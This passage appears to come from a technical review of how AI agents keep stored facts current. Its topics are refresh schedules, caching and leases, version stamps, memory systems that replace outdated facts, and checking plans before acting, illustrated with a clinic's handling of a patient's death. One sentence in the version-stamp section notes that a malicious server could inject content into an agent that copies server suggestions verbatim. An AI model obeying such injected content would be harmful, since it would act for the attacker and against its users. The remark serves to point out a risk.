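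*Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling* (Azar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2018) extends the problem to items of unequal importance. Its method skips an item when its importance divided by its rate of change falls below a threshold, which depends on the budget and the other items. The method chooses items at random with set frequencies, so its numbers differ a little from those in the table. The fastest-changing item would get about 0.3 checks a day out of the five available if all items were equally important, and about 3.7 if it were five times as important as the others. To set a good schedule, a clinic therefore needs to know how often it uses each fact and how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how fast the fact changes.

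### What happens when the refreshing stops

*ChurnBench*, the simulated company with a ledger of every change, can test refresh schedules directly. The agent's system keeps copies of company data and refreshes them at different intervals: one day for staff status and licence assignments, seven days for prices, and 30 days for contract terms. With scheduled refreshing on, Singh and colleagues found 7 freshness errors in 180 questions one day after the system built its copies, 4 after 14 days and 4 after 28 days. They had first expected errors to increase over time.

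They then turned the refreshing off and kept everything else the same.

| Freshness errors in 180 questions | Copies built 1 day earlier | Copies built 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh on | 7 | 4 |
| Refresh off | 7 | 45 |

After one day, refreshing made no difference because almost nothing had changed. After 28 days without refreshing, 20 of the 45 errors came from prices, 15 from staff status and 10 from licence assignments. The copies of contract terms were just as old but caused no errors because the terms rarely changed. With refreshing on, all 4 errors came from prices, which changed fairly often but were refreshed every seven days. Errors therefore depend on how often a fact changes relative to its refresh interval, and a long interval is harmless for a fact that hardly ever changes.

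The agent's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 36.7%, a drop of 51 correct answers. Freshness errors account for 41 of these. Some of the other ten may have come from combining an old copy with live data, which the test counts as a reasoning error.

The experiment used one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in one agent program, and the company was invented. The gap between 4 and 45 is too large to be chance, but it does not predict how many errors a real company would have. The researchers set some rates of change by their own judgement, and the 14-day run used a different model setting from the other two. The agent did poorly even with fresh data, mainly because 109 of the 180 questions asked for figures the researchers had not set the system up to find.

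Singh and colleagues also found that a common safety metric, the number of times a copy passes its time limit, can mislead. The count was zero with refreshing on, because no copy reached its limit, and also zero with refreshing off, because the program had stopped checking the limits. A clinic whose dashboard shows no overdue records could be in either situation, so it should store the time of the last successful refresh for each type of fact and raise an alert when that time is too old.

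### Expiry dates and validators

With an expiry date, an agent checks a fact only when it needs to use it. The web has worked this way for decades. HTTP, the set of rules browsers and servers use to exchange pages, lets a server state how long others may reuse a copy, for example 3,600 seconds. *HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) calls this period the freshness lifetime, and calls the copy "stale" once it ends, even if the original has not changed.

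A copy's age is the time since the original server produced or last confirmed it, including any time spent in other caches, so copying it again doesn't reset its age. The clinic's agent needs to measure the age of its nightly copy of Mr Doyle's chart the same way.

If the server doesn't specify how long a page stays fresh, a cache may estimate it, typically as 10% of the time since the page last changed. A page that has stayed the same for 100 days would then be treated as fresh for ten more days.

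After the lifetime ends, the cache can check whether its copy is still current without downloading the page again. The server sends each version of a page with a validator, either the date of the last change or a short label called an entity tag. The cache sends the validator back, and the server replies with either "304 Not Modified" or the new version. If the cache can't reach the server, it may sometimes use the old copy, unless the server has forbidden this. A cache without a clock must revalidate every copy before each use. That would also be a sensible default for an agent that can't tell how much time has passed.

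Revalidation works only if servers support it. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) reports that only 11.3% of servers in a small live test replied "not modified". The requests took 565 milliseconds on average, compared with a median of 915 for a full download, so even a successful check saved little time.

The right expiry time depends on the type of result. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that an encyclopedia look-up may stay valid for weeks, while a sensor reading may expire in seconds. Mansoor and colleagues estimated half-lives, the time by which half the results of a given type have changed, and simulated 31,201 searches using day-old copies. With fixed expiry times based on those half-lives, 23.1% of reused results were based on pages that had changed. Reusing a result only if its estimated chance of change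 was low enough reduced this to 3.3% and still avoided 98% of searches.

For any one type of question, the second rule also sets an expiry time, but a much shorter one, because it accepts only a 10% risk that a stored answer is out of date. Answers to news and financial questions, which have a half-life of 15 hours, reach that limit after about an hour and a half. The experiment therefore shows that expiry times should be based on the risk someone is willing to take, and that a half-life is usually far too long. It does not show that expiry times are a bad idea.

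A version that also used features of each question and website had an error rate of 0.1%. But it could reuse far fewer results on two other sets of questions, so its advantage may not carry over to new uses. All these rates overstate how often the answers were wrong, since only about a third of the page changes affected the answer.

### Leases

An HTTP lifetime estimates how long a page will stay the same, but the page may change sooner. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposes a guarantee instead, for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server will not change the file without that computer's approval. If another user wants to change it, the server requests approval from every leaseholder, and each one discards its copy when it approves. If a leaseholder doesn't respond, the server waits until that lease expires and then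 makes the change.

A missing reply therefore causes a delay but not an error, and short leases keep the delay short. They also add little traffic. Gray and Cheriton calculated from recorded file use and a mathematical model that a 10-second lease would need 90% fewer messages to keep copies consistent than checking at every use. Total server traffic would fall by 27%, to within 4.5% of the level with a lease that never expires.

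The clinic's calendar could give the agent a two-minute lease on the 9:20 slot while the agent asks a patient to confirm. If the agent crashes, the slot becomes free again when the lease ends. But a lease works only when the source controls the fact. Mr Doyle can move house without the clinic's permission, so his address can have an expiry date but not a lease.

### When the source announces changes

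Refetching wastes effort when nothing has changed. Busa-Fekete and Zimmert cite an estimate that up to 53% of search engines' visits to web pages find no change. An agent can avoid many unnecessary fetches if the source notifies it of changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a feature in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A program can subscribe to a file or database record and receive a notification when it changes.

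Announcements of changes are often poor evidence, however. Many websites publish a sitemap, a list of their pages that can include the dates of changes. Busa-Fekete and Zimmert studied a set of pages whose sitemaps earlier researchers had assumed to be perfect. They found that fewer than 20% of the announcements corresponded to a real change and that fewer than half of the changes were announced. Part of the problem is that people disagree about what counts as a change. A website may announce a corrected typo that a search engine would ignore.

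The researchers' formula shows what an agent can infer from such a channel. Let s be the share of changes that the source announces, p the share of announcements that are real, and n the number of announcements since the last check. Then:

chance that the fact still holds = e^(−(1−s)ht) × (1 − p)^n

Suppose patients tell the clinic about half of their moves. After a year without an announcement, the chance that a patient has moved is 5%, compared with 10% if patients never announced moves. If only one announcement in five is real, a single announcement raises the chance to about 24%, which is high enough to justify calling the patient but too low to justify changing the address on file.

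The formula assumes that the channel works. If it breaks, the agent receives no updates and may conclude that nothing has changed. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026), a design for messages between agents, has the source send a "heartbeat" every 60 seconds by default, even when it has no updates. A missing heartbeat suggests that the connection is broken. Subscriptions also end after an hour unless the subscriber renews them, so a source doesn't keep sending messages to an agent that no longer exists.

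A heartbeat shows only that the channel works. The link between a death register and the clinic can run perfectly for months while the register has no report of Mr Doyle's death. The clinic would still need to reconfirm from time to time that he is alive, but less often.

### Version stamps on stored advice

Agents also store advice. Suppose the clinic's agent sends an order to a pharmacy's system, which rejects it because it lacks the approval code the insurer requires. The system suggests the right code, and the agent saves it. If the insurer later changes the code, the agent will keep sending the old one and its orders will be rejected again.

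Wu and Canedo (2026), in *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, propose adding something like HTTP's validators to the advice a server sends an agent. Each suggestion is labelled with whether it is worth storing and which table of reference data it came from. Every later response, including a successful one, lists the current version of each table, so the agent can tell when a table has changed and advice based on it may be wrong. Wu and Canedo reject time limits for this purpose because, with these versions, there is no need to guess how long advice will stay valid.

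The main experiment tested seven models on a simulated payment service, with 36 tasks per run. After the eleventh task, a promotional code changed, which made one stored fix wrong. After the twenty-third, the version of another table changed without affecting any stored fix. The results table covers four of the models. In the "row by row" setting, the server named the entry that had changed, and the agent discarded only the advice based on that entry.

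| Model | First attempts that succeeded, no invalidation | Row by row | Tokens saved compared with no memory, no invalidation | Row by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 100% | 22% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33% | 100% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 28% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 11% | 5% | 9% |

The first two result columns cover tasks that needed the promotional code. They leave out the first such task after each change, since no agent could yet know about the change.

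Discarding too much advice also did harm. In another setting, the agent discarded all advice from a table whenever the table's version changed, typically losing four pieces of advice when only one was wrong. On an unrelated type of task, the first-attempt success rate for four of the models fell from 67% to zero. Invalidating advice row by row restored it to 67%. When an insurer changes the rule for one drug, the clinic's agent should likewise keep what it has learned about the others.

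Claude Sonnet 5 kept its stored advice correct but rarely used it. It tended not to add a field missing from the original request, even when the server had named the field. Correct memory therefore does not guarantee correct action, and Wu and Canedo recommend testing whether a model will apply valid advice before building a memory system for it.

The version information added about 15% to the size of the server's responses. Both test services are artificial, and real ones may be harder to adapt. If the server's owner forgets to update a version, the agent keeps the wrong advice indefinitely. A malicious server could also insert its own content into the agent's next request, because the agent is instructed to copy the server's suggestions word for word.

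Version stamps work well for facts that an organisation sets, such as approval codes and refill policies, but they are of little use for facts about people, because nobody updates a version number when someone dies.

### Asking people and checking registers

Health insurers and benefit agencies have long had to reconfirm facts about people, and their rules combine the three designs.

Since 2022, the No Surprises Act, a US law, has required health insurers to verify the entries in their directories of doctors at least every 90 days. Insurers must also have a procedure for removing doctors whose details they can't verify, and must update an entry within two business days of hearing about a change from the doctor. The law therefore combines a refresh schedule, an expiry date and a duty to act on reported changes. Under the law, a patient who relied on a listing that wrongly showed a doctor as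 in-network pays only what they would have paid for an in-network doctor.

Doctor directories have had far more errors than the freshness formula predicts for a 90-day refresh interval. If 20% of doctors changed their details each year, the formula gives an average of 97% correct entries. Yet auditors found many wrong addresses and phone numbers in Medicare Advantage directories at a time when federal guidance already directed insurers to contact doctors every quarter. The formula assumes that every check takes place and gets the right answer, but a busy practice may ignore the form or approve it without reading it, and shortening the interval would not fix that.

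Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Under a law passed in July 2025, states must compare their members with the Death Master File at least once a quarter from January 2027. The law's definition of the file excludes deaths reported by states, so the required search covers only the less complete version. Repeating the search every quarter will not find deaths missing from that version. States may also use other sources, and their own death certificates would be an obvious choice.

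If the file lists a member, the state must treat this as confirmation of the death and end the person's coverage. If the person turns out to be alive, the state must restore coverage back to the date of removal. This covers the unpaid bills, but it doesn't undo the harm to a patient who could not get insulin for weeks. A phone call before the removal could prevent that harm with little effort.

Pension funds often ask pensioners to confirm that they are still alive. The US Social Security Administration sends many of the people it pays abroad a questionnaire every year or two. If they don't reply, it sends a second one, and suspends payments if that also goes unanswered. Retired employees of India's central government must prove once a year that they are alive, and can do so with a fingerprint or face scan. These checks can reveal deaths that no register lists, because a dead pensioner can't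 reply, although a relative may forge an answer. They also burden living pensioners, some of whom are ill, confused or far from anyone who can act as a witness.

A clinic that uses any of these methods has to record what it checked and when. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has a record type for this called VerificationResult. It can hold the date of the last check, the date of the next one, the source, and whether that source can send updates automatically. Another field records what should happen if a check fails, from a warning to rejecting the information. For Mr Doyle's address, the clinic could record that he confirmed it in person on 3 March and that the next check is due in September. HL7, the organisation behind the standard, still rates this record type as immature, so the clinic's software may not support it, but the same fields would work in an ordinary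 database.

### When people do not reply

The main objection to expiry dates for facts about people is that living, eligible people often fail to reply to requests for confirmation. Suppose a clinic writes to 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have died, and 30% of the living don't answer. Of the 314 patients who don't reply, 294 are alive. If the clinic recorded all 314 as dead, 94% of those records would be wrong.

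Medicaid ran into this problem on a large scale. During the Covid-19 pandemic, states kept almost everyone enrolled in return for extra federal money. From April 2023, they had to check everyone's eligibility again. By September 2024, more than 25 million people had lost coverage, according to the health policy organisation KFF. About 69% of them lost it for procedural reasons, such as not returning a form, rather than because the state had found them ineligible.

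Some of these people were no longer eligible. Somebody who has found a job with health insurance has little reason to return the form. But before the checks began, the federal health department predicted that 6.8 million people would lose coverage while still eligible. In a KFF survey in early 2024, almost half of the people who had been removed were back on Medicaid, and nearly a quarter had no insurance. The survey included people removed for any reason, so it can't show how many of the procedural removals were mistakes, but the number who returned suggests that there were many.

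One response is a grace period. Medicaid members who lose coverage because they didn't return the form can generally send it within 90 days and have their case reconsidered without a new application. This makes mistakes easier to reverse, but the person has no coverage in the meantime. Continuing the benefit during the grace period helps more, although the programme then pays for some people who have died or left. Pension agencies can suspend payments fairly safely because they can pay the arrears later, whereas a clinic can't make up for missed seizure medication that way.

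A second source can show which of the patients who don't answer are still alive. If the clinic telephones the 314 silent patients and reaches 80% of the living ones, 79 remain, of whom 20 have died. This raises the share who have died from 6% to 25%. That is still too low to justify ending a prescription, but the list is short enough for staff to contact relatives and pharmacies.

The clinic can also skip the question when it already has recent evidence. Federal rules require states to try to renew Medicaid coverage from data they hold, such as wage records, before they send a form. According to KFF, states completed about 60% of successful renewals after the pandemic this way. The method depends on software that applies the evidence to the right person. In 2023, federal officials found that 29 states and the District of Columbia had been checking whole households together, so a child who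 still qualified could lose coverage because a parent's renewal needed a form. States had to restore coverage to nearly half a million people, many of them children.

The clinic's agent can use a blood test from last week to reconfirm that a patient is alive, and a conversation with the pharmacist to reconfirm the patient's choice of pharmacy. If there is no recent evidence and the patient doesn't answer, the agent should mark the fact as unconfirmed and pass the case to staff, but it should not stop essential refills.

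## Replacing an old fact and everything derived from it

Suppose Mr Doyle's daughter tells the clinic that he has died, and a nurse records the news in the right chart. The agent still has to recognise which stored fact the news replaces, and then find everything that was based on that fact, such as a standing refill or a queued reminder. Recognising the old fact is easy when it is in a status field, but much harder when the agent keeps its memory as thousands of short sentences, because nothing marks which older sentence is about the same thing.

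### Recognising which stored fact has changed

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests the first task with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or the holder of a public office. The facts and their dates come from Wikidata, a public database. Murshed used 424 facts to tune the methods and the other 468 to test them. Each memory system receives the successive versions of a fact as sentences, in the order they became true, and then has to find the current one.

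Many memory systems use similarity search, which returns the stored sentences closest in meaning to the question. Suppose a system has stored "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, later, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A question about his current team matches both sentences about equally well. In the test, similarity search almost always found the right person or organisation, but it put an outdated version of the fact first for 53.0% of questions.

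Sorting the top two results by date raised the share of questions for which the current version ranked first from 46.4% to 92.5%. Most facts had only two versions, which made them easy to sort. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, the share was only 53.3%, because both results could be outdated.

Another approach is to keep one version of each fact and replace it when a newer version arrives. The system then has to check whether a new sentence describes a fact it already stores. This is the record linkage problem that Fellegi and Sunter studied, applied to sentences instead of patient files.

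Exact name matching put the current version first for 97.2% of questions when every sentence used the subject's full name. But people usually give the full name once and then shorten it, so that "Marcelo Ebrard" becomes "Ebrard". When Murshed shortened the later mentions wherever possible, exact matching fell to 16.9%. It could no longer connect later sentences to the first one, and it split 89.3% of the facts across several entries.

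| How the system recognises the same fact | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similar meaning | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Similar spelling, in stored sentences only | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Table of short names, in stored sentences only | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Similar spelling, in stored sentences and questions | 98.9% | 83.1% |
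| Table of short names, in stored sentences and questions | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Perfect recognition, in stored sentences only | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Even perfect recognition of the stored sentences reached only 82.7% with short names. The system kept the right version but searched for it by similarity, and a question about "Marcelo Ebrard" may not closely resemble a sentence about "Ebrard". Using the same spelling comparison to identify whom the question is about raised the result from 71.4% to 83.1% without any new information.

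These results are optimistic because the questions always used full names and the spelling method worked from a list containing only the people and organisations in the questions. With a longer list of 2,995 names, the method fell about 20 points behind perfect recognition of the stored sentences. The method also can't connect "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi by spelling, so a system needs a table of nicknames.

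A clinic can avoid much of this difficulty because it has patient numbers. If the agent attaches Mr Doyle's number to each note as it writes it, it doesn't have to guess later who "Mr D" was, though it still has to work out which fact about him has changed.

### Old versions left beside new ones

An agent's language model usually reads several search results, so Murshed gave the top five to two models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, and asked them for the current fact. The table covers the test with full names.

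| What the system does | Current version first | Old and current versions both in the top five | Qwen correct | GLM correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Sorts the two best results by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Matches names in the question, keeps every version | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Matches names in the question, keeps one version | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

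Sorting by date doubled how often the first result was correct, but Qwen gave fewer correct answers. The outdated versions were still among the five results, and Qwen tended to answer from whichever version came last. Sorting put the current version at the top, farthest from the question. When Murshed reversed the order of the same results, Qwen's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 70.3%.

The systems in the last two rows returned the same sentence first for all 468 questions. They differed only in the other four results, where only one of them left old versions of the fact. Their accuracy differed by 65.6 points for Qwen and 29.5 for GLM, yet scoring only the first result would rate them as equal.

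Poikarayil and colleagues found that the models they tested often chose an outdated statement over its replacement. When they raised the limit on the text a model received from 64 to 512 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 45% to 32%, even though the text always included the newest statement. Retrieving more results can therefore make an agent less accurate even when the results include the right fact.

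Showing dates is a simple remedy. When Murshed added the year to each sentence, Qwen scored 98.3% with both of the last two systems, and GLM scored 95.7% with every version and 97.2% with one. Those dates were correct and showed when each fact became true. The date of a nightly copy would not help the clinic's agent, because two conflicting addresses could have the same date.

### Overwriting a fact or marking it invalid

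A system can overwrite the old sentence, or it can keep the old sentence, mark it invalid, and search valid sentences first. In Murshed's test, both designs put the current version first equally often when they had a good method for recognising two versions of the same fact. Marking took more space, with 995 stored sentences compared with 467 for overwriting.

The designs differ most after a false match. Suppose the clinic receives a new address for another Mr Doyle and files it under the patient. Overwriting erases the patient's correct address, so the clinic has to ask him for it again. If the agent has only marked that address invalid, staff can restore it from the agent's records once they discover the mistake.

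Someone still has to notice the mistake, and until then the wrong address ranks above the right one. When Murshed's system matched sentences by similar meaning, it often joined different facts. With that matching, marking the old version put the current one first for 82.1% of questions, and overwriting the old version did so for 85.9%.

In their basic form, both designs also assume that the last report to arrive is the most current. Suppose a patient gives the clinic a new address in May, and in June an insurer sends a file with the address from April. The agent would replace the new address with the old one. Murshed simulated this by delivering an outdated report last for a quarter of the facts. The score for overwriting with exact names fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. Replacing a fact only when the incoming report has a later date prevented the entire drop. But that rule needs reliable dates,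 and it scored 48.8% when the dates were scrambled.

#### Three memory systems in use

Murshed also tested Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem, three software packages that give agents a long-term memory. The test used 150 of the facts, written as 329 sentences. Qwen2.5-14B decided what each package should do with a new sentence and answered the questions, without dates.

| System | What it does with an old version | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names |
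|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 0.1.118 | Updates or deletes it | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | Keeps it beside the new one | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | Marks it invalid, then ignores the mark | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | Marks it invalid and ranks it lower | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem | Rewrites it | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Plain similarity search | Keeps it beside the new one | 57.3% | 42.7% |

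The older Mem0 release had the model choose whether to add, update or delete a memory, which resulted in 149 updates and 31 deletions. In version 2.0.11, the usual function for storing a memory can only add, so the store held 857 entries after processing 329 sentences. Mem0 also doesn't return the dates when a fact started and stopped being true, so a clinic using it could not easily apply the remedy of showing dates.

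Graphiti marked 157 outdated facts as invalid, out of 179 replacements in the data, but its default search didn't use those marks. Ranking valid facts first raised the share of correct answers by 30 percentage points.

LangMem's results depended on the model that made the decisions. With GLM-4.6 making them, LangMem merged separate facts into career histories, such as a list of a racer's teams with their years. Correct answers fell from 83.3% to 61.3%, partly because GLM had added later events from its training.

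This part of the study is small, and later releases may behave differently. Still, it shows that a product description is not enough to determine whether an agent will use the current fact. A clinic can test this after every software update by storing an address, then a newer one, and asking the agent where it would send a letter.

### Following the links from a changed fact

Once the agent has found the outdated fact, it has to deal with whatever depended on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*PACMI*, 2026) propose a memory that stores these dependencies as links. A "supports" link connects a fact to a claim based on it, and a "used-by" link connects a claim to a decision that relied on it.

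Suppose a travel agent's memory contains the fact that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January. The fact supports the claim that the hotel is suitable for a trip, and the agent used that claim when it decided to book. Then it learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI proceeds as follows:

1. A language model compares the news with up to six stored memories and classifies each relation, for example as a duplicate, an update, a contradiction or unrelated. Fixed rules then correct some of these classifications.
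2. The memory that the news directly updates becomes "superseded". Here, that is the note about available rooms.
3. The program follows the links from that memory. The claim that the hotel is suitable becomes "needs verification", and the decision to book becomes "historical only".
4. Memories that no link reaches stay "active", even if their wording is similar. A note about another hotel is unaffected.
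5. When someone asks a question, the search favours active memories for questions about the present and older ones for questions about the past. A separate check looks for questions that assume a superseded fact.

PACMI deletes nothing. Its approach comes from truth maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s and 1980s that recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when a reason no longer held.

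Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 invented cases, each with six memories, one piece of news and three questions. It answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the next best method, which linked related notes but did not track whether they were still valid. The whole difference came from questions worded as if the outdated fact were still true, where PACMI scored 97% and the other method 71%. A method that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had overwritten the earlier facts.

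The check on the question's assumptions contributed more to these scores than the links did. Accuracy fell to 83% without the check and to 96% without following links, and the second drop could be due to chance. Each case had just six memories and the model usually read five entries, so it almost always saw the news and could work out the consequences.

For a clinic, the links probably matter more than these scores suggest. A model that reads about Mr Doyle's death can refuse to plan his next visit when someone asks. But a scheduled refill goes out without anyone asking the model, so the program has to find the refill and stop it.

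### Looking for effects that nobody linked

Wang and colleagues gave PACMI the correct links, but a real agent would have to create them. Chao and colleagues propose CUPMEM, a memory design that works without stored links. It files each memory under one of ten areas of a person's life, such as health, location or transport, and a more specific topic within it.

When a user reports a broken leg, a language model extracts the new fact about the user's health. The program then collects older memories about health and about areas that an injury could affect, such as transport, along with a limited number from other areas. The model decides whether to keep each memory, archive it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown.

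The "unknown" mark is useful when news rules out the old fact without supplying a new one. If a user breaks his leg, the agent can infer that he no longer cycles to work, but not that he takes the bus. An agent that can only mark facts "valid" or "replaced" might keep the old belief because it has no replacement. A clinic could also mark a patient's address "unknown" when the post office returns a letter, so that its agent doesn't rely on the old address.

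When someone later asks a question, CUPMEM identifies what the question assumes and checks it against these decisions. The model then answers using only the memories that are still valid, instead of choosing among everything the search returns.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on *STALE* from 8.7% to 68.0%. It helped most with questions that assumed the old belief. GPT-4o-mini alone failed all of these, while CUPMEM answered 78% correctly when the old and new remarks were about the same fact and 75% when the new one affected the belief indirectly. CUPMEM was worse at using the new fact in a plan than at rejecting an outdated assumption. When a request depended on the changed fact without mentioning it, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43% in the same two cases, lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the full conversation without a special memory.

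### Plans made from an older version of a fact

A plan can be out of date even when every fact the agent now holds is current. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) distinguishes observation currency, where the agent's copies match the latest versions at their sources, from derivation currency, where the versions used to make the plan are still the latest.

In one example, an agent makes a shipping plan from version 3 of an order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. Another agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest version of the order, both up to date in its memory, and ships the goods anyway.

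In 28 of 30 tests run without any check on the plans, the plan was based on the original order or requirement. In 15 of those 28, the agent carrying out the plan had already received the revised version and still took the wrong action.

To prevent this, each plan in the PlanFence system stores links to the exact versions of the facts behind it. Before an important action, PlanFence follows these links back, through any intermediate steps, to the facts that the application lists as relevant. It then checks each source for the fact's current version. If a fact has changed, PlanFence fetches the new version and lets the agent revise the plan once. If the revised plan also fails the check, or a link is missing, PlanFence blocks the action.

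Chen and colleagues tested whether the stored versions make the difference by changing only the information they gave to S-Bus, an existing checking program. When a second agent took over a plan from the first, S-Bus detected none of 30 changes using only its record of what the second agent had read, but all 30 when they also gave it the stored versions the plan was based on.

PlanFence was then tested with live agents on 30 tasks in which a requirement changed after the planning stage. Agents that refreshed their memory only after choosing an action got all 30 wrong, and agents with PlanFence got all 30 right. In a further test, an agent that refreshed its facts before choosing picked the right action in 28 of 30 tasks. None of the tasks succeeded, because another agent later in the process still had the old requirement and undid the correct action.

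PACMI would start from the news of Mr Doyle's death and look for things to cancel, while PlanFence would start from his refill order and check whether the facts behind it had changed. A clinic could use both, since PlanFence can catch an order that PACMI missed.

Summaries, search indexes and caches derived from an old fact also need correcting. *PLACEMEM* (Ganguly, 2026) links them to their source facts, so that correcting a fact also invalidates whatever was derived from it. In a 48-turn test with a simulated language model, the system reused outdated material 17 times without invalidation and never with it. In a second test, a small real model answered 27 questions after corrections. It got all of them right with invalidation and all of them wrong without it, and response times were almost the same. Both tests were simple, and the second only asked the model to repeat a corrected label.

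### What should change after Mr Doyle's death

A confirmed death affects the items in the clinic's records differently.

| Item | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The status "alive" | Mark it superseded from 10 June and record who reported and confirmed the death |
| Standing refill | Cancel it, and tell the pharmacy to cancel any order it has already received |
| Queued reminders | Cancel them |
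| Next month's appointment | Cancel it and free the slot |
| Note that he prefers morning calls | Keep it as history only |
| Diagnoses, medicines and test results | Keep them unchanged |
| Last Tuesday's count of patients due for a flu vaccination | Correct it if he had already died by then, and leave him out of new counts |
| His daughter's telephone number | Keep it active |
| Contact with the family | Create a task for a named member of staff |

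A patient's clinical history stays true after he dies. He still took the drug and had the test, and a doctor may need those facts to complete a death certificate or answer the family's questions. An agent that deleted or hid the whole chart would make correct information unavailable.

The last row describes new work rather than a correction. Someone may need to offer condolences, arrange the return of equipment or explain what to do with leftover medicines. A system that only searches for things to invalidate would never create these tasks, so the clinic has to write them into the agent's instructions.

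Marking the refill invalid in the agent's memory doesn't cancel an order that has already reached the pharmacy. The agent has to send a cancellation and confirm that the pharmacy received it. It should first stop whatever could go out soonest, such as a reminder due within the hour. A corrected vaccination count can wait until evening.

The clinic can use one rule that makes any future message, visit or prescription for a patient depend on the patient being alive, rather than linking Mr Doyle's status to every reminder separately. The program can then use his patient number to find most of the items it has to cancel.

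If the report turns out to be about a different Mr Doyle, the clinic has to reverse these changes, so the agent should record which report caused each one. It can then restore the refill, unless something else had also stopped it, such as his doctor ending the prescription on 5 June. Staff may also have to find him a new appointment and ask whether he missed any doses. Until someone confirms the death, the agent should put reminders and appointments on hold instead of cancelling them.

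### Missing links and excessive invalidation

A rule based on the patient number misses facts stored elsewhere. Mrs Doyle's chart may say her husband drives her to her appointments. That note depends on his being alive, but it is filed under her number. If nobody has linked the two charts, the agent will keep booking visits she has no way to get to.

The published results don't show how often this would happen. Wang and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is to run PACMI with links that a language model created and with links that the researchers deliberately damaged. PlanFence has the same weakness because it doesn't check facts that the application failed to list.

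Declaring every record the planner saw would fix that problem. Chen and colleagues note that no change to those records would then go unnoticed, but the agent would have to revise or block more plans. If a refill order depended on Mr Doyle's entire chart, a new note about his preferred calling time would delay his medicine.

A program that follows links can also change too much. For example, the daughter may be a patient herself and share a telephone number with her father. If the program treats the shared number as a dependency, it might cancel her appointments too. Similarly, some of the agents in Wu and Canedo's payment experiment did worse because they discarded all the advice from a changed table.

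Like *STALE*, PACMI's test can't measure how often a system discards beliefs that still hold. Every memory that the test's links reach should change, so a system can't follow them too far. A better test would include news that changes nothing and links that the system should not follow.

### When the model misjudges a conflict

Most of these designs rely on a language model to decide whether new information replaces an old fact, but the model can fail to connect the two. Murshed gave GLM-4.6 each new sentence along with the four most similar stored ones, and asked which, if any, described the same fact. With short names, the right sentence was among the four in 86.1% of the cases where the system already held the fact, but the model still left 52.4% of facts split across several entries. It seldom merged different facts. The comparison with the best methods is somewhat unfair to the model,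 since they had a list of names and it did not.

A model can also delete facts that the new information does not affect. Murshed rebuilt an earlier method called ERASE, which retrieves the five stored facts closest to each new one and asks a model whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. Qwen2.5-14B deleted some facts about people whom the new sentence did not mention, and for 13.3% of the questions, no version of the relevant fact remained in the search results. With GLM-4.6, this happened for only 1.3% of questions, and 98.0% of the final answers were correct, more than with any of the three packages. A stronger model makes this approach much safer, but wrong deletions are still permanent.

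The new information may be false. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on long conversations with 12 simulated users. In some conversations, a later statement falsely contradicted a stable fact, so the system should have kept the original. The best system, MemOS, answered 43.75% of questions about these facts correctly, while Mem0 and LangMem each answered 19.4% correctly. LangMem did best of the six when the later statement was a real update, but it still answered only 49.7% of those questions correctly. A system that readily accepts new information may also be more likely to accept false information.

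An agent can't settle a conflict between two reports by date alone. Suppose a nurse speaks to Mr Doyle on Monday, and on Tuesday a neighbour tells the clinic that he died last week. The neighbour's report is newer, but the nurse's call is better evidence of whether he was alive on Monday. The agent should compare who observed what, and when, before it changes his status. Here it should pause his reminders, leave his refill in place and ask the nurse to call him again.

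## Checking again at the moment of action

Suppose again that the clinic's agent prepares Mr Doyle's refill on Monday and sends it on Thursday, but he dies on Tuesday and his daughter calls on Wednesday. A commit check would catch the change by comparing the order with the corrected chart just before the agent sends the order.

### The gap between checking and acting

Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. A program checks a fact and acts on it later, and the fact changes in between. The gap often lasts only milliseconds in ordinary programs, but it is longer for an agent because its language model has to read each result and choose the next step. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, puts the time between when an agent reads shared data and when it writes at seconds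 to minutes. If a person has to approve the action, the gap can last days.

If Mr Doyle's chart changes once a week on average, the chance that it changes in a 10-millisecond gap between reading and acting is about one in 60 million. Between Monday and Thursday, the chance is about 35%. Each extra step before the agent acts lengthens the gap for everything it has already read. If it looks up the prescription first, then the insurance and then the pharmacy's stock, its information about the prescription, which matters most, will be the oldest.

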